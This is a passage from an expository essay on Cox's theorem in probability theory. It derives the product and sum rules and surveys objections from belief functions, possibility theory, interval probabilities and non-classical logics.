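Carnap excludes such functions by requiring regularity, a condition in addition to the five. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its purpose is to avoid ruling out any logical possibility in advance. It also ensures that the ratio is defined for every condition that is not a contradiction. For a language with finitely many individuals, m and c then determine each other, so calling either one more fundamental only describes the order of the definitions. Van Horn is right about the order in the construction, but the requirements it has to meet are about the conditional notion. This is a good reason to group Carnap with Jeffreys and Popper instead of with Kolmogorov.

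For infinitely many individuals, Carnap considers languages with 1, 2, 3 and more individuals and takes the limit of c(A,X) as the number grows, if it exists. Sums and products carry over to limits, so the two rules still hold, but regularity may fail. If all state descriptions have equal weight, the weight of "every ball is red" is 1/2 for one ball, 1/4 for two and 1/2ᴺ for N, which approaches 0. A logically possible law can therefore have an unconditional probability of 0.

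Conditional values can remain well defined even when the unconditional weights tend to zero. Take "every ball is red" as the query and "either every ball is red or none is" as the condition. For N balls the weights are 1/2ᴺ and 2/2ᴺ, so the degree of confirmation is 1/2 at every stage, and so is the limit. Taking the limits of the weights before dividing would give 0/0, as in Hájek's example of the random point. The value 1/2 still comes from unconditional weights, since each finite stage starts with them, but in the infinite language c is no longer simply a ratio of unconditional probabilities.

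## Conjunction: how the product rule is derived

Carnap's convention on multiplication specifies how to calculate the support for "A and B". In his axiom for conjunctions, Cox assumed only that the plausibility of "A and B" given X is some function of two other plausibilities, that of A given X and that of B given "A and X".

Cox illustrates the axiom with a traveler's tale. Sir John Maundeville wrote in his *Travels* that on a clear day people could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat. For this to be probable on his word, it must be probable that he wrote from memory, not imagination. Assuming he did, it must be probable that his memory had not failed in the long years since his visit to the region. And assuming he was honest and remembered correctly, it must be probable that he, or the people he relied on, had really seen the Ark. Cox finds this doubtful, since Maundeville also wrote that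 the mountain was seven miles high and that people had climbed it only once since the Flood.

We judge each step on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. If Maundeville made the story up, it doesn't matter how good his memory was. Cox saw the same structure in a long bank statement, where one mistake in addition makes the final balance wrong, and in a run of luck at dice, which any single roll can end. He concluded that one principle covers testimony, memory, long calculations and games of chance.

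### Two ways to group three propositions

Call the unknown calculation F. The axiom is then

(A and B)|X = F(A|X, B|(A and X))

Multiplication has this form, but so does the weakest-link rule, which returns the smaller input.

Cox narrows the choice by adding a third proposition, C. Write

- x for A|X
- y for B|(A and X)
- z for C|(A and B and X)

We can calculate the plausibility of "A and B and C" in two ways. If we group it as "A and (B and C)", the inputs are x and the plausibility of "B and C" given "A and X". By the axiom, the second input is F(y,z), so the whole conjunction has plausibility F(x, F(y,z)). If we group it as "(A and B) and C", the inputs are the plausibility of "A and B", which is F(x,y), and z, so the whole conjunction has plausibility F(F(x,y), z).

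Both groupings make the same claim, so the results must agree:

F(x, F(y,z)) = F(F(x,y), z)

This is the associativity equation. It excludes some rules that might look reasonable, such as taking the average. With x = 0.8, y = 0.4 and z = 0.4, averaging y and z first gives 0.4, and averaging that with x gives 0.6. Averaging x and y first gives 0.6, and averaging that with z gives 0.5. Under averaging, the plausibility of a claim would therefore depend on where the parentheses are placed.

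### Solving the equation

In his 1961 book, Cox solves the equation with calculus, assuming that F is differentiable. (The proof in fact differentiates twice, so F needs second derivatives too.) Write F₁ for the rate at which F changes with its first input and F₂ for the rate at which it changes with its second. Differentiating the associativity equation with respect to x, and then with respect to y, gives

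F₁(x, F(y,z)) = F₁(F(x,y), z) · F₁(x,y)

F₂(x, F(y,z)) · F₁(y,z) = F₁(F(x,y), z) · F₂(x,y)

Dividing the lower equation by the upper one removes the factor F₁(F(x,y), z). If G stands for the ratio F₂/F₁, what remains is

G(x, F(y,z)) · F₁(y,z) = G(x,y)

and multiplying both sides by G(y,z) turns this into

G(x, F(y,z)) · F₂(y,z) = G(x,y) · G(y,z)

Now differentiate the equation for G(x,y) with respect to z, and the equation for G(x,y) · G(y,z) with respect to y. The left sides come out the same. Since G(x,y) does not contain z, its derivative is 0, so the derivative of the product must be 0 as well. The product G(x,y) · G(y,z) therefore does not depend on y, although y appears in both factors. This is possible only if y cancels, which means that G has the form

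G(x,y) = a · H(x)/H(y)

for some constant a and some function H of one variable. Substituting this back gives the two rates of change of F:

F₁(y,z) = H(F(y,z))/H(y)

F₂(y,z) = a · H(F(y,z))/H(z)

Small changes dy and dz in the inputs therefore produce a change dF in the output such that

dF/H(F) = dy/H(y) + a · dz/H(z)

Each term now involves only one variable, so we can integrate them separately. Let P be the function whose logarithm is the integral of 1/H. Integrating and then taking exponentials gives

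C · P(F(y,z)) = P(y) · P(z)ᵃ

where C is a constant of integration (no longer the third proposition).

To find a, we put this result back into the associativity equation. One grouping raises P(z) to the power a², and the other raises it to the power a, so a must be 1 or 0. If a were 0, F would ignore its second input, and "A and B" would always be exactly as plausible as A. Podobnik and Živko (2005), in *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions*, exclude this kind of solution by requiring F to increase with both inputs. That leaves a = 1. If we write P(A|X) for the value that P assigns to the plausibility A|X, the result is

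C · P(A and B|X) = P(A|X) · P(B|A and X)

This is the product rule, apart from the constant. The plausibilities themselves may not multiply, but their rescaled values do.

F(x,y) equals F(y,x) because P(x) · P(y) equals P(y) · P(x). The axiom did not require F to be symmetric.

Halpern stresses that the calculus uses no assumptions about plausibility. It applies to any smooth function that satisfies the associativity equation. Assumptions about plausible reasoning are therefore needed only to establish the equation, and the grouping argument establishes it only for values that some propositions actually have.

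The equation has a long history. According to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *The Quantitative Rules* (1994), work on it began with Niels Henrik Abel in 1826, and the mathematician János Aczél solved it in 1966 without assuming that F is differentiable. Aczél's proof fills eleven pages, which is why Jaynes presents Cox's instead. Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, gives Aczél's conditions. F has to be continuous and strictly increasing in both inputs, so that raising either one always raises the output. There is then a continuous, strictly increasing function g for which

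g(F(x,y)) = g(x) + g(y)

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, with the exponential of g as P. So the product rule does not depend on smoothness, provided we have another reason to believe F is strictly increasing.

### The value of certainty

To find out what C is, let B be the same proposition as A. "A and A" is equivalent to A, so the result becomes

C · P(A|X) = P(A|X) · P(A|A and X)

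If P(A|X) is not 0, we can divide by it to get C = P(A|A and X). A is certain given A, so C is the value of certainty. Because C is a constant, this value is the same for every proposition.

The equation leaves the value of C open. Cox notes that "three chances in ten" uses a scale on which certainty is 10, and "95 per cent certain" uses one on which it is 100. On the scale of ten, "odd" has the value 5 for a fair die, and "below 4" given "odd" has the value 6.67. Their product is 33.3, and dividing by C = 10 gives 3.33 for "odd and below 4", which is one third of certainty. Dividing every value by C in advance makes certainty 1 and removes the constant from the rule. This loses no information, since multiplying by 10 restores the original values.

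### A rule that does not look like multiplication

Suppose someone combines plausibilities between 0 and 1 by the rule

F(x,y) = xy/(x + y − xy)

With x = y = 1/2, the numerator is 1/4 and the denominator is 3/4, so F = 1/3. The product xy is 1/4, so this person seems to be breaking the product rule.

The rule satisfies the associativity equation. Taking reciprocals gives 1/F = 1/x + 1/y − 1, so for three propositions, the reciprocal of the conjunction's plausibility is 1/x + 1/y + 1/z − 2 under either grouping. If all three values are 1/2, this is 4, so the conjunction has plausibility 1/4.

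We can therefore use Cox's method to find the rescaling. The rates of change are F₁ = F²/x² and F₂ = F²/y², so G(x,y) is x²/y², which has the required form with H(u) = u² and a = 1. The integral of 1/u² is −1/u plus a constant, and choosing 1 as the constant gives certainty the value 1:

P(x) = exp(1 − 1/x)

For x = 1/2 this is exp(−1), or about 0.368, and for x = 1/3 it is exp(−2), or about 0.135. Since exp(−1) × exp(−1) = exp(−2), the rescaled values multiply as the product rule requires. A plausibility of 1/2 on this person's scale corresponds to a probability of about 0.368.

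Podobnik and Živko mention another scale, the logarithm of the probability, on which the product rule becomes addition and certainty has the value 0. The table shows the fair die on four scales, and its last column gives the rule that combines the first two values into the third.

| Scale | "Odd" | "Below 4" given "odd" | "Odd and below 4" | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.333 | xy |
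| Chances in ten | 5.00 | 6.67 | 3.33 | xy/10 |
| Logarithm of probability | −0.693 | −0.405 | −1.099 | x + y |
| The scale of the example | 0.591 | 0.712 | 0.477 | xy/(x + y − xy) |

Multiplication itself is therefore partly a matter of convention. What the derivation excludes is a rule that no rescaling can turn into multiplication.

### Why these two inputs?

The derivation starts from the claim that the plausibility of "A and B" given X depends only on A|X and B|(A and X). Jaynes defends this by describing how we might decide whether "A and B" is true. We first decide whether A is true, and the relevant plausibility is A|X. If A is false, so is "A and B", whatever B is. If A is true, we still have to decide whether B is true, and we now know A, so the relevant plausibility is B|(A and X). We don't need B|X once we have these two plausibilities.

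We can also try other combinations of inputs. The four obvious candidates are A|X, B|X, A|(B and X) and B|(A and X). Van Horn counts fifteen ways of choosing one or more of them, or nine if we treat choices that differ only by swapping A and B as the same.

Two extreme cases eliminate most of the smaller choices. If A is a tautology, "A and B" is equivalent to B, but A|X and A|(B and X) are both certain whatever B is, so a rule using only these two plausibilities would give every B the same plausibility. If A and B are the same proposition, A|(B and X) and B|(A and X) are both certain, so a rule using only these would give every A the same plausibility.

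The separate plausibilities A|X and B|X are a more tempting choice of inputs, but they do not determine the plausibility of the conjunction. In Jaynes's counterexample, it is quite plausible that the next person you meet has blue eyes, quite plausible that they have black hair, and reasonably plausible that they have both. It is also quite plausible that their left eye is blue, and quite plausible that their right eye is brown, but extremely implausible that both are true. Similarly, when a fair die is rolled, "odd" and "even" each have probability 1/2 and their conjunction has probability 0, while the conjunction of "odd" with itself has probability 1/2. No function of the two separate probabilities can give both results, because the inputs are 1/2 and 1/2 in each case.

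The only sets that survive are Cox's pair and the larger sets that add one or both of the remaining plausibilities to it. The engineer Myron Tribus claimed in 1969 to have eliminated the larger sets too, but Van Horn is not convinced. Tribus argued that some of them require plausibilities on contradictory conditions, but we could assign those an arbitrary value, and he left another set as an exercise for the student. Van Horn admits that no argument for Cox's pair is completely compelling, and prefers the pair because it is the simplest choice and nobody seems to dispute it.

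Podobnik and Živko later offered a proof that only Cox's pair works. Part of it is short and convincing. Suppose that F also used A|(B and X). Since "A and (B and A)" is equivalent to "A and B", we can replace B with "B and A" without changing the conjunction. Given "A and X", "B and A" is exactly as plausible as B, so Cox's two inputs stay the same. But the extra input becomes the plausibility of A given "B and A and X", which is certainty. F must therefore give the same result with the original extra input as with certainty, so the extra input's value makes no difference.

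The argument against using all four inputs is weaker, because it depends on their varying independently. They are linked, since the product rule gives the same result whether we start with A or with B. For the die, the four values are 1/2, 1/2, 2/3 and 2/3, and the square root of their product is 1/3, the correct probability of "odd and below 4". This four-input rule works for every probability function. It is a roundabout version of the product rule, but it shows that the proof does not eliminate four-input rules in general, so ruling them out still depends partly on an appeal to simplicity.

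### Why should the numbers be enough?

The axiom also implies that the subject matter of A and B affects the plausibility of their conjunction only through the two input plausibilities. If a conjunction about the Ark and a conjunction about a die have the same two inputs, they must be equally plausible.

Two propositions can have the same plausibility even when we know very different things about them, but the axiom allows this difference to affect a conjunction through its second input, B|(A and X). Suppose one coin is fair, while another has either two heads or two tails and we have no idea which. Heads on the first toss has probability 1/2 for both coins, but two heads in a row has probability 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the other. This is consistent with the axiom because the second inputs differ. Given heads on the first toss, heads on the second has probability 1/2 for the fair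 coin and is certain for the other.

The derivation needs the same F for every condition. In the grouping "A and (B and C)", we combine B and C on the condition "A and X", whereas in the other grouping every combination is on the condition X. If F could change when we added A to the condition, the two results would contain different functions, and the associativity equation would not follow. If a skeptic like Venn insisted on one rule for testimony and another for dice, Cox's argument could still apply within each subject, but it would provide no rule for a conjunction across the two, such as "the witness told the truth and the die came up odd".

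Even critics of Cox tend to accept this axiom. Halpern calls it very reasonable for anyone who already measures belief with real numbers. The computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, who developed a rival theory of uncertainty, also consider it sensible. Their *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories* (2013) objects mainly to Cox's other axiom, on negation.

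### The weakest link and strict increase

However, Dubois and Prade dispute the extra assumptions Cox uses to get from the axiom to multiplication. Their example is the weakest-link rule, F(x,y) = min(x,y), which satisfies the associativity equation because both groupings return the smallest of the three values. But no rescaling P can turn it into multiplication, because min(x,x) = x would require P(x) = P(x) · P(x), which holds only when P(x) is 0 or 1.

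This rule handles the blue and brown eyes correctly because it takes the smaller of A|X and B|(A and X), not of A|X and B|X. A brown right eye is very implausible given a blue left eye, so the rule makes the conjunction very implausible too.

We can build a complete plausibility function that follows the rule. Give the faces of a die these grades:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
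| Grade | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

To find A|X, take the face with the highest grade among those compatible with X, and call it the leader.

- If A is false of the leader, A|X is the highest grade among the faces that satisfy both A and X, or 0 if there are none.
- If A is true of the leader, A|X is 1 minus the highest grade among the faces that satisfy X but not A, or simply 1 if there are none.

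If we know only that the die shows one face, the leader is 1. "Odd" is true of 1, and the highest-graded even face is 2, so "odd" has plausibility 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. Given "odd", the leader is still 1 and the only face not below 4 is 5, so "below 4" has plausibility 0.90. "Odd and below 4" fails for 2, 4, 5 and 6. The highest-graded of these is 2, so the conjunction has plausibility 0.70, the smaller of 0.70 and 0.90. The same rule holds for every other choice of A, B and X. The plausibility of not-A is always 1 minus that of A, so the function also satisfies Cox's axiom on negation.

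This way of grading is close to possibility theory, which gives "A or B" the plausibility of its more plausible part. In *The Reasonableness of Possibility From the Perspective of Cox*, Snow (2001) argues that possibility theory is reasonable by Cox's standards, because possibility measures satisfy Cox's equations when no two elementary cases have the same grade.

Cox's assumption that F is differentiable excludes the minimum, which has a kink where x and y are equal. Dubois and Prade fairly reply that this assumption is purely technical and that common sense gives no reason for it. But Aczél's version of the proof also excludes the minimum, and it assumes that F is strictly increasing instead of differentiable. The minimum is not strictly increasing, since if y is 0.7, raising x from 0.8 to 0.9 leaves min(x,y) at 0.7. Dubois and Prade acknowledge that Cox's result requires strict increase,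 and Van Horn notes that the minimum is allowed if we only require that F never decrease. Cox's own proof also depends on strict increase, because the ratio G divides by F₁, which is 0 for the minimum whenever x is greater than y.

Strict increase can be required only above the lowest possible value. As Halpern (2011) points out in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine*, if one input has that value, so does the output, whatever the other input is. For example, if A is impossible, "A and B" remains impossible however plausible B becomes.

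Jaynes considers strict increase common sense. If new information makes A more plausible and leaves B|(A and X) unchanged, "A and B" should become more plausible, unless B is impossible given A. Van Horn more cautiously says that almost everyone would agree the conjunction should not become *less* plausible, and that many but not all people think it should become more plausible.

Suppose the bank statement in Cox's example has 100 entries, each correct with plausibility 0.99 given that the earlier ones are. By the product rule, the plausibility that all of them are correct is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. By the weakest-link rule, it is 0.99, the same as for a single entry. Strict increase also excludes rules that err in the opposite direction, such as F(x,y) = max(0, x + y − 1), which satisfies the associativity equation but gives plausibility 0 that all 100 entries are correct.

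Cox says that a long bank statement is less likely to be right than a short one, which contradicts the weakest-link rule when all the entries are equally reliable. He uses this comparison to introduce an axiom, but the axiom does not include it. Someone who uses plausibilities only to rank possibilities could reply that a bank statement is as doubtful as its most doubtful entry, so adding entries that are no more doubtful does not change its rank. The grades for the die show that this ranking is coherent, but it cannot reflect how many small chances of error add up to a large one. Anyone who wants a measure of plausibility to reflect this has a reason to require strict increase, even before accepting the product rule.

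Aczél also used a different premise that excludes the minimum. He assumed that if A and B cannot both be true, their separate plausibilities determine the plausibility of "A or B". Halpern reports that Dubois and Prade's own example violates this premise. The grades for the die violate it too. "1" has plausibility 0.70, and "2" and "2 or 3" both have plausibility 0.30, so the premise requires "1 or 2" and "1 or 2 or 3" to be equally plausible, but their plausibilities are 0.75 and 0.80. If numbers alone should determine the plausibility of a conjunction, it is hard to see why they should not also determine the plausibility of a disjunction whose parts exclude each other.

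## Negation: how the sum rule is derived, and who rejects its premises

The product rule does not connect the plausibility of a statement with that of its denial. It also leaves the scale partly open, since the squares or square roots of probabilities multiply just as probabilities do. Cox settles both matters with his axiom for negation, according to which the plausibility of A given X determines that of not-A given X. For some function f,

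(not-A)|X = f(A|X)

Cox introduces the axiom through Venn's remark about conclusions we reach by weighing conflicting arguments. When people judge from experience how likely an event is, each past occurrence strengthens the case for it and each failure to occur strengthens the case against it. An argument that makes A more probable therefore makes not-A less probable, and Cox thought every school could agree on this. But the axiom also requires the value of A to determine the value of not-A exactly. The two values could move in opposite directions without meeting this requirement, and critics have concentrated on the difference.

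### From double negation to the sum rule

Since "not not-A" is equivalent to A, applying f twice must return the original value:

f(f(x)) = x

This restriction is weak, since 1 − x, √(1 − x²) and (1 − x)/(1 + x) all satisfy it. To narrow the choice, Cox uses the product rule, on the scale where plausibilities multiply and certainty is 1.

Suppose that A implies B. For example, A could be "the die shows 1" and B "the die shows an odd number". Let y be the plausibility of not-A given X, and z the plausibility of B given X. Then, given X, A has plausibility f(y) and not-B has plausibility f(z). We can calculate the plausibility of "B and not-A", which in the die example means "3 or 5", in two ways.

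One way to calculate the plausibility of "B and not-A" starts with B. Because A implies B, "A and B" is equivalent to A, and the product rule gives f(y) = z · A|(B and X). So given "B and X", A has plausibility f(y)/z and not-A has plausibility f(f(y)/z). Multiplying by z gives z · f(f(y)/z) for "B and not-A".

The other way starts with not-A. Because A implies B, B is equivalent to "A or B". By De Morgan's law, denying an "or" means denying both parts, so not-B is equivalent to "not-A and not-B". The product rule then gives not-B the plausibility f(z)/y on the condition "not-A and X", so B has plausibility f(f(z)/y) on that condition. Multiplying by y gives y · f(f(z)/y). The two results must agree:

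z · f(f(y)/z) = y · f(f(z)/y)

For the fair die, y is 5/6 and z is 1/2. If f(x) = 1 − x, both sides are 1/3, the probability of "3 or 5". If f(x) = (1 − x)/(1 + x), the left side is 9/26 (about 0.346) and the right side is 5/14 (about 0.357), so someone who used this function would give the same statement two different plausibilities.

To find every function that passes the test, Cox assumes that f has a second derivative. Write u for f(y)/z and v for f(z)/y. The equation and its derivatives with respect to y, to z, and to both are

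z · f(u) = y · f(v)

f′(u) · f′(y) = f(v) − v · f′(v)

f(u) − u · f′(u) = f′(v) · f′(z)

u · f″(u) · f′(y)/z = v · f″(v) · f′(z)/y

Multiplying the top equation by the bottom one cancels the separate factors y and z. Using the middle two to replace f′(y) and f′(z) then leaves an equation with only u on one side and only v on the other:

u · f″(u) · f(u) / ([u · f′(u) − f(u)] · f′(u)) = v · f″(v) · f(v) / ([v · f′(v) − f(v)] · f′(v))

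Both sides are the same expression, and u and v can vary independently, so the expression must equal a constant c. After rearrangement,

f″(x)/f′(x) = c · [f′(x)/f(x) − 1/x]

Integrating once gives f′ = k · (f/x)ᶜ for some constant k. Integrating again gives f(x)ʳ = k · xʳ + m, where r stands for 1 − c and m is another constant. (If c is 1, f is a multiple of a power of x, which cannot satisfy both of Cox's equations.) Putting the result back into the equation for y and z shows that m = k², and double negation then requires k = −1. Hence

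xʳ + f(x)ʳ = 1

With r = 1, this is the sum rule.

### The exponent r

Suppose someone's plausibilities obey the product rule and have r = 2, so the squares of the values for A and not-A must sum to 1. If A has the value 0.6, not-A must have the value 0.8, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The values themselves sum to 1.4, but they represent the probabilities 0.36 and 0.64. Squaring every value restores the sum rule and preserves the product rule.

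The exponent is therefore a choice of scale, but only one choice makes the values of A and not-A add up to 1. Van Horn finds it by taking the value of a statement that is exactly as plausible as its denial, and raising all values to the power that turns this one into 1/2. In the example this value is √(1/2), or about 0.707, so the power is 2.

Van Horn's version of the proof also replaces Cox's assumption that f has a second derivative with the assumption that f never increases, because information that makes A more plausible should not make not-A more plausible too. Double negation prevents two different plausibilities of A from giving the same plausibility of not-A, so f must strictly decrease. It also cannot jump, because a jump would leave a gap in the values that plausibilities can take, and Van Horn assumes that there are no gaps. Critics of the negation axiom can accept that f would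 have these properties if it existed, because they object to the assumption that it exists.

### "Or", and why the addition stops at finite lists

The two rules together give the rule for "or". By the product rule, "A and B" and "A and not-B" have the combined probability

P(A given X) × [P(B given A and X) + P(not-B given A and X)]

and the sum rule makes the bracket equal to 1. So we can split the probability of A into the part where B is true and the part where it is false. Now "A or B" is the denial of "not-A and not-B", and splitting not-A in the same way gives

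P(A or B given X) = 1 − P(not-A and not-B given X)

= 1 − [P(not-A given X) − P(not-A and B given X)]

= P(A given X) + P(not-A and B given X)

Splitting B by whether A is true turns the last term into P(B given X) − P(A and B given X), which completes the rule. If A and B exclude each other, their probabilities add.

Cox extends this by induction to any finite number of statements. If exactly one of W statements must be true and all are equally probable, each has probability 1/W.

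Induction extends the sum rule to any finite number of exclusive statements, but not to infinitely many. The textbook theory also assumes that the rule holds for infinitely many exclusive statements if they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Cox's premises do not imply this. If one of Easwaran's whole numbers is drawn so that none is more probable than any other, each must have probability 0, yet some number is certain to come up. Finite additivity permits this, but the textbook theory does not, because it requires the probabilities to add up to 1 and an infinite sum of zeros is 0.

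### Belief functions

The best-known theory in which f does not exist is the theory of belief functions, which the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976. It allows evidence to support a set of possibilities without dividing the support among the set's members. Each set gets a share of the support, the shares add up to 1, and the belief in A is the sum of the shares of the sets whose members all make A true.

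Suppose a witness tells you that a die came up odd. You give the report a weight of 0.6 and know nothing else about the roll, not even whether the die is fair. You then assign 0.6 to the set of odd faces and the remaining 0.4 to the set of all six faces.

| Statement | Belief in it | Belief in its denial |
|---|---|---|
| "Odd" | 0.6 | 0 |
| "Even" | 0 | 0.6 |
| "Below 4" | 0 | 0 |
| "Above 6" | 0 | 1 |

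"Below 4" gets 0 because neither set lies wholly within the faces 1, 2 and 3, and its denial gets 0 for a similar reason. Three statements have the value 0, but their denials have 0.6, 0 and 1, so the belief in a denial is not a function of the belief in the statement.

*Probability Disassembled* (2007), by the philosopher of science John Norton, gives a case where this seems the better description. An atom of radium-221 has a half-life of 30 seconds, so decay within 30 seconds has probability 0.5. We have no idea how long an atom will last if it is of the first radioactive element mentioned in the first nuclear chemistry textbook of 2100, and giving its decay within 30 seconds a probability of 0.5 looks like an excessive commitment. But under the sum rule we can't lower the value for decay without raising the value for no decay. A belief function can give both statements 0. If we suspect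 that textbook writers like short-lived elements, we can raise the value for decay to 0.1 and leave the value for no decay at 0.

Philippe Smets, who worked on belief functions, raised the same issue on a mailing list. In *About Cox approach*, he complained that Jaynes had defended the conjunction axiom at length and the negation axiom hardly at all. He proposed requiring only that the values of A and not-A add up to at most 1. A reply, *Re: About Cox approach*, defended Cox by arguing that any evidence for A is evidence against not-A. On this view, believing A more without believing not-A less would make sense only if both could be true.

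Another message in the thread replied with the example of a patient who develops a cough. Before the cough, the belief in lung cancer is 0.000001, the belief in no lung cancer is 0.95, and the remaining 0.049999 is uncommitted. Afterwards, the belief in lung cancer is 0.00001, the belief in no lung cancer is still 0.95, and the uncommitted part has shrunk to 0.04999. The added belief in lung cancer came from the uncommitted part, so nobody has to suppose that the patient both has and lacks the disease.

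The cough does count against "no lung cancer" in another way. It lowers the maximum belief the statement could have, if all the uncommitted belief went to it, from 0.999999 to 0.99999. This maximum is always 1 minus the belief in the opposite statement. Belief functions therefore keep Cox's idea that evidence for one side is evidence against the other, but they need two numbers for each statement to express it, the belief and its maximum. The two numbers for A determine the two for not-A.

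Possibility theory also needs two numbers, because the possibility of A does not always determine the possibility of not-A. "A or not-A" is certain, and it is as possible as its more possible part, so at least one of A and not-A must have possibility 1. If A has possibility 1, the possibility of not-A can be anything from 0 to 1. Dubois and Prade therefore describe an uncertain event by both its possibility and its necessity.

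Van Horn accepts that the negation axiom is tied to the use of a single number. If the plausibilities of A and not-A could vary independently, we would need two numbers to describe our uncertainty about A. Shafer thinks a second number is worth having, mainly to represent ignorance. The chief example is whether there are living beings in orbit around Sirius. If we treat "life" and "no life" as equally probable, life gets 1/2. If we treat "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets" as equally probable, life gets 1/3. The probability of life depends on how we divide up the possibilities, although we seem to be equally ignorant in both cases.

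Van Horn replies that we are not equally ignorant in the two cases. The longer list includes planets without life but leaves out life without planets, so whoever wrote it knows that life requires planets, and different information can lead to different probabilities. This reply removes the inconsistency, and the example does not contradict Cox's axioms anyway, because both assignments obey the sum rule. But the reply does not show that someone who knows only that life requires planets should assign 1/3. Van Horn concedes that there are too many methods for representing ignorance by probabilities and no general agreement on which to use.

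### Degrees that we cannot compare

If every plausibility is a real number, then for any two statements, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible. Keynes denied in 1921 that all statements can be compared this way. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, he thought, reason may not require us to judge rain more plausible than no rain, less plausible, or equally plausible.

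The mathematician Bernard Koopman later built a theory on comparisons alone, each of the form "A given X is no more probable than B given Y". A person makes these comparisons by intuition, subject to nine axioms. As Fine explains in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*, Koopman did not require every pair to be comparable. To introduce numbers, he assumed that for every n there are n mutually exclusive statements that are equally probable given that one of them is true, as with the tickets in a fair lottery.

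There is then a probability function that never reverses the person's comparisons, although it may rank statements the person left unranked. Like Cox's probabilities, this function is only finitely additive. Fine adds that the lottery assumption alone does not make it obey the product rule. Koopman assumed a version of that rule in his axioms for comparisons instead of deriving it.

Lotteries also suggest how a degree of support could be an interval. Someone may consider rain more probable than drawing one of three chosen tickets out of ten and less probable than drawing one of seven, but have no opinion on how it compares with drawing one of four, five or six. Their plausibility for rain is then the interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

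Norton uses intervals to argue that some degrees are incomparable. An interval's width reflects the quality of the evidence. Replacing a statement by its denial turns an interval [a, b] into [1 − b, 1 − a], which leaves both [0.01, 0.99] and [0.49, 0.51] unchanged. But it should also reverse any ranking between them, because a more plausible statement has a less plausible denial. So neither interval can rank above the other. They are not equal either, since the first represents very weak evidence and the second represents almost exactly balanced evidence.

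Representing plausibility with real numbers also requires transitivity, so if A is more plausible than B, and B more than C, then A is more plausible than C. Norton's counterexample has three hypotheses that all imply the same evidence but differ in three virtues, such as simplicity, scope and explanatory power.

| | Virtue 1 | Virtue 2 | Virtue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | High | Medium | Low |
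| Hypothesis 2 | Medium | Low | High |
| Hypothesis 3 | Low | High | Medium |

If the evidence favors whichever hypothesis does better on most of the virtues, it favors hypothesis 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1.

The physicist Ariel Caticha replies to both objections in *Quantifying Rational Belief* (2009). We can compare statements in many respects, including how much we want them to be true, how relevant they are and how many bits it takes to write them down, and no single number captures all of these. Caticha claims only that a number can capture the intensity of rational belief, and regards this as a tautology because an intensity can only be greater or smaller. On this account, transitivity is part of what "more believable" means.

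This is a good answer to the example of the three hypotheses, where the majority rule combines several respects into one ranking, but it is less convincing about intervals. If intensity is by definition measured by a single number, Norton can accept the definition but deny that evidence always gives a statement an intensity. Replacing the narrow and the wide interval with single numbers loses the difference in evidence that the intervals were supposed to record.

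Van Horn defends single numbers on more practical grounds. They are the simplest option, and they let us choose between actions by weighting each outcome's value by its probability. With intervals, each action can have a range of expected values, and when the ranges overlap, this method may not identify a best action. That is a reason to settle on a number when we have to act, but it doesn't show that the evidence determines one.

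A compromise is to represent a person's opinion by a set of probability functions, whose values for rain lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Each function obeys the sum and product rules, so Cox's result could apply to every member of the set, though not to the set as a whole. Norton calls this representation a convenient fiction, because an ignorant person holds none of the possible beliefs rather than all of them at once. Cox's argument does not rule out the compromise, because it assumes from the start that we use a single number.

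### Changing the logic

Cox's derivation uses double negation, De Morgan's law and the law of excluded middle, which says that "A or not-A" is certain. *The Algebra of Probable Inference* treats these laws as part of the algebra of propositions, needing no defense. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), the philosopher Mark Colyvan objects that the theorem's conclusion can be no more general than this logic. He argues that excluded middle is inappropriate in many areas where people are uncertain, so the theorem cannot show that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty.

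Vague statements are the most familiar difficulty. If Jim is five feet eleven, "Jim is tall" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, however much we know about his height. Van Horn distinguishes vagueness from uncertainty. After seeing Jim sitting at a table, we may be unsure whether he is over six feet, but that statement is either true or false, and it has a degree of plausibility. "Jim is tall" has a degree of *truth* instead. When a vague remark matters as evidence, we can condition on the precise statement "Mary said that Jim is tall".

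This works well for evidence, but it helps less when the vague statement is the one whose plausibility we want to know. Someone who wants to know how plausible it is that Jim is tall must first choose a cutoff or ask a different question. Van Horn keeps the theorem correct by restricting it to true-or-false statements, but Colyvan's objection was about the theorem's scope.

Intuitionistic logic drops excluded middle for another reason. In it, "A or not-A" holds only when we have a way to establish one of the two. A implies "not not-A", but the converse can fail, so the two may differ in plausibility and Cox's equation f(f(x)) = x loses its justification. Weatherson (2003), in *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, defines a class of probability functions for any given logic, and for classical logic these are the ordinary ones. If the probabilities of exclusive alternatives still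 add, P(A) + P(not-A) equals the probability of "A or not-A". In intuitionistic logic this can be below 1, so A and not-A can both have low values, much as they can in a belief function.

A different change, motivated by quantum mechanics, keeps double negation and De Morgan's law. Measuring an electron's spin along any direction gives one of two results, up or down. Standard quantum logic represents each result by a line in a plane, with different lines for different directions. "And" gives what two lines have in common, "or" gives the smallest space that contains both, and "not" gives the perpendicular line.

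In classical logic, "A and (B or C)" is equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)". Let A be "up along the vertical", B "up along the horizontal" and C "down along the horizontal". "B or C" covers the whole plane, so "A and (B or C)" is just A. But the lines for A and B meet only at a point, which represents the contradiction, and so do the lines for A and C. "(A and B) or (A and C)" is therefore also a contradiction.

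Cox's rule for "or" fails as well. If the electron is prepared so that A is certain, then B has probability 1/2 and "A and B" has probability 0. The rule gives "A or B" the probability 1 + 1/2 − 0 = 3/2, but the correct value is 1.

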